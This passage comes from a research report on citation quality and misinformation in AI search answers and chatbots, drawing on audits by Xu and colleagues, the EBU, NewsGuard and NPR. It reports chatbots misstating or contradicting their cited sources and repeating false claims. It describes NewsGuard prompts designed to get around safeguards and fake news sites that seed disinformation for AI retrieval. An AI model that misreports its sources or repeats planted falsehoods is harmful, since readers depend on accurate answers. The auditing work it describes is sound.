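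These results are mixed for the patient. The journal's article is recent and contains evidence, which should help it against old forum threads. But its cautious wording could make it less likely to be cited first, because hedging had that effect on pages in the test. Adding scientific references did not help a page in Wan and colleagues' experiment with older models. Models may have become better at recognising evidence since then, though the two tests used different subjects.

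The experiment can't show how much a journal's reputation helps, because Vishwakarma and colleagues removed the publishers' names. They also used only product reviews and gave each model two pages. A model may also cite one page first but repeat the other's claims where the two disagree.

### Good sources, wrong answers

An answer can cite a good source and still misreport it. Xu and colleagues used an AI model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the cited pages. In a sample of 100 claims, the model's judgements matched those of human reviewers on 98.

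| Relation to the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported clearly or in general terms | 89.0% |
| Absent from every cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The 11% figure for unsupported claims is probably too high. The researchers did not read cited social media posts or videos, which may have supported some of the claims, and pages such as weather forecasts had changed before the researchers could check them. If the unread posts and videos supported every claim they could have supported, the figure would fall to about 5%. Claims in health overviews were supported more often than average, at 94.8%, but only 74 of the overviews were about health.

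Small error rates add up over a whole answer. Overviews made 13 claims on average, and 58% contained at least one that the researchers classed as unsupported. The credibility of the sources had little to do with how well the claims matched them, so better sources alone would not fix this problem. A supported claim can also be false, because an overview that accurately repeats a forum's false claim would count as supported.

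Journalists found more serious problems in chatbots' answers about the news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a test in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports significant problems in 45% of the answers and sourcing problems in 31%. The EBU was still using these figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

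The EBU (2025) also reported major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, in 20% of the answers. 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, largely because of poor sourcing. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. The BBC had found more errors in a smaller test earlier in 2025.

These rates are much higher than the 11% for AI Overviews, but the EBU's figures are the share of answers with at least one significant problem, while Xu and colleagues' 11% is a share of individual claims. The share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim, 58%, is the closer comparison, although many of those claims may have been minor.

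### Tests with known false claims

NewsGuard tests chatbots on false claims already spreading online. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), NewsGuard asks about each of ten claims in three ways. One question is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one is meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Each chatbot answered only 30 questions, so individual scores are imprecise. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude had the lowest rate, at 10% (three answers). Perplexity corrected every false claim in 2024 but repeated almost half in 2025.

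Adding search may have contributed to the increase. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points to two changes developers made between the tests, which were giving chatbots web access and having them decline fewer questions. Both changes made some answers more accurate but also spread more misinformation. The test can't separate the effects of the two changes.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a lower rate for January 2026, when 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time. NewsGuard uses claims from current news, so easier questions could explain part of the drop.

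In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and ordinary search. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers chose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. They asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots pointed out the error.

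On average, the chatbots corrected the false story in about three-quarters of cases. NPR also found that chatbots were less likely than search engines to leave the story entirely unchallenged, even though it counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries on search pages failed more often than the ordinary results, although Google's AI Overviews corrected most of the stories.

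The July test did not include questions designed to defeat safeguards, which may be one reason the chatbots did better on it than in NewsGuard's own audits. Google objected that such questions are rare and that some of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context. In one of Meta AI's answers, for instance, a warning that officials had not confirmed the story came only in the sixth paragraph.

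### Sites that publish false stories for AI to find

Some of these false stories come from sites that imitate real news outlets. Sadeghi (2024), in *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*, reported on a NewsGuard test of stories from a network of fake local newspapers. Chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers and cited the fake papers as authorities. Pro-Russian networks have since used AI to write more articles. Even if few people read such a site, its articles can reach the public if a chatbot retrieves them.

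It is unclear how much these networks change AI answers. The errors may occur because the networks publish enough articles to crowd out accurate ones, or because reliable outlets haven't covered the story, so a search finds mostly the networks' articles. NPR describes a working paper in which Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found support for the second explanation. AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Both conditions may matter, but publishers can change only the supply of reliable sources.

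In NPR's test, AI answers and ordinary search results linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at mostly similar rates, so AI products do not seem especially prone to citing them. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers where it failed to correct a false story. The sites may have caused these failures, or the failures may have involved stories that few other outlets had covered.

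A published correction can help because a chatbot's search can find one that most people would miss. Mike Caulfield, an expert on online research at the University of Washington, told NPR that the only correction for some conspiracy theories was in Turkish, and the chatbot found it. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published articles about them.

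Wack and other researchers also found that models may do much better on such questions after training on fact-checking articles. This suggests that training on a correction can provide a benefit that search alone does not reliably provide. If fact-checkers opt out of AI training, models could lose that benefit even when search tools can still open the articles.

### What replaces a source that blocks retrieval

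None of these audits compares a product's citations before and after a publisher blocks it. They measure the quality of the sources that remain, so a product could score well even if the best source on a question is missing. Xu and colleagues warn that their data may omit publishers that used Google's search controls to stay out of AI Overviews.

Yang's lists of the most-cited outlets are weak evidence about how blocking affects citations. The *New York Times*, one of the refusing sites in Fan and colleagues' training experiments, was the fifth most-cited news outlet for Perplexity but was not in the top 20 for OpenAI or Google. Blocking could explain this, but so could licensing deals or differences between search indexes. OpenAI's models most often cited Reuters and the Associated Press, which cover many of the same events as the *Times*. Google's models most often cited indiatimes.com,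 which Yang's ratings class as low quality. So the outlets cited in place of a blocked newspaper could be better or worse than the newspaper itself.

Allaham and Diakopoulos worry that low-quality AI-written pages could gain influence as reputable news sites block AI crawlers. Their audit did not test whether blocking has this effect.

Average credibility scores would be a poor way to detect the loss of a single source. A typical AI Overview cites eight pages, so replacing a page that scores 0.86 with one that scores 0.41 would lower the average by only about 0.06. But if the lost page were the only one with the liver warning, the patient would not get the warning she needed. The overview could still cite eight respectable pages about the two drugs, none of which mentions taking them together.

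Lost visits may lead more publishers to block these products. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. They also found advertising on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite.

Researchers could study which sources replace a publisher's pages by comparing citations before and after the publisher changed its settings. For example, Google introduced a switch in June 2026 that lets publishers leave AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues finished collecting their data less than two months earlier and have published the data and their code. Other researchers could repeat some of the queries and compare those that used to cite a departing publisher with those that never did. They would need to record which pages took the publisher's place and whether the answers still contained the facts that its pages had supplied.
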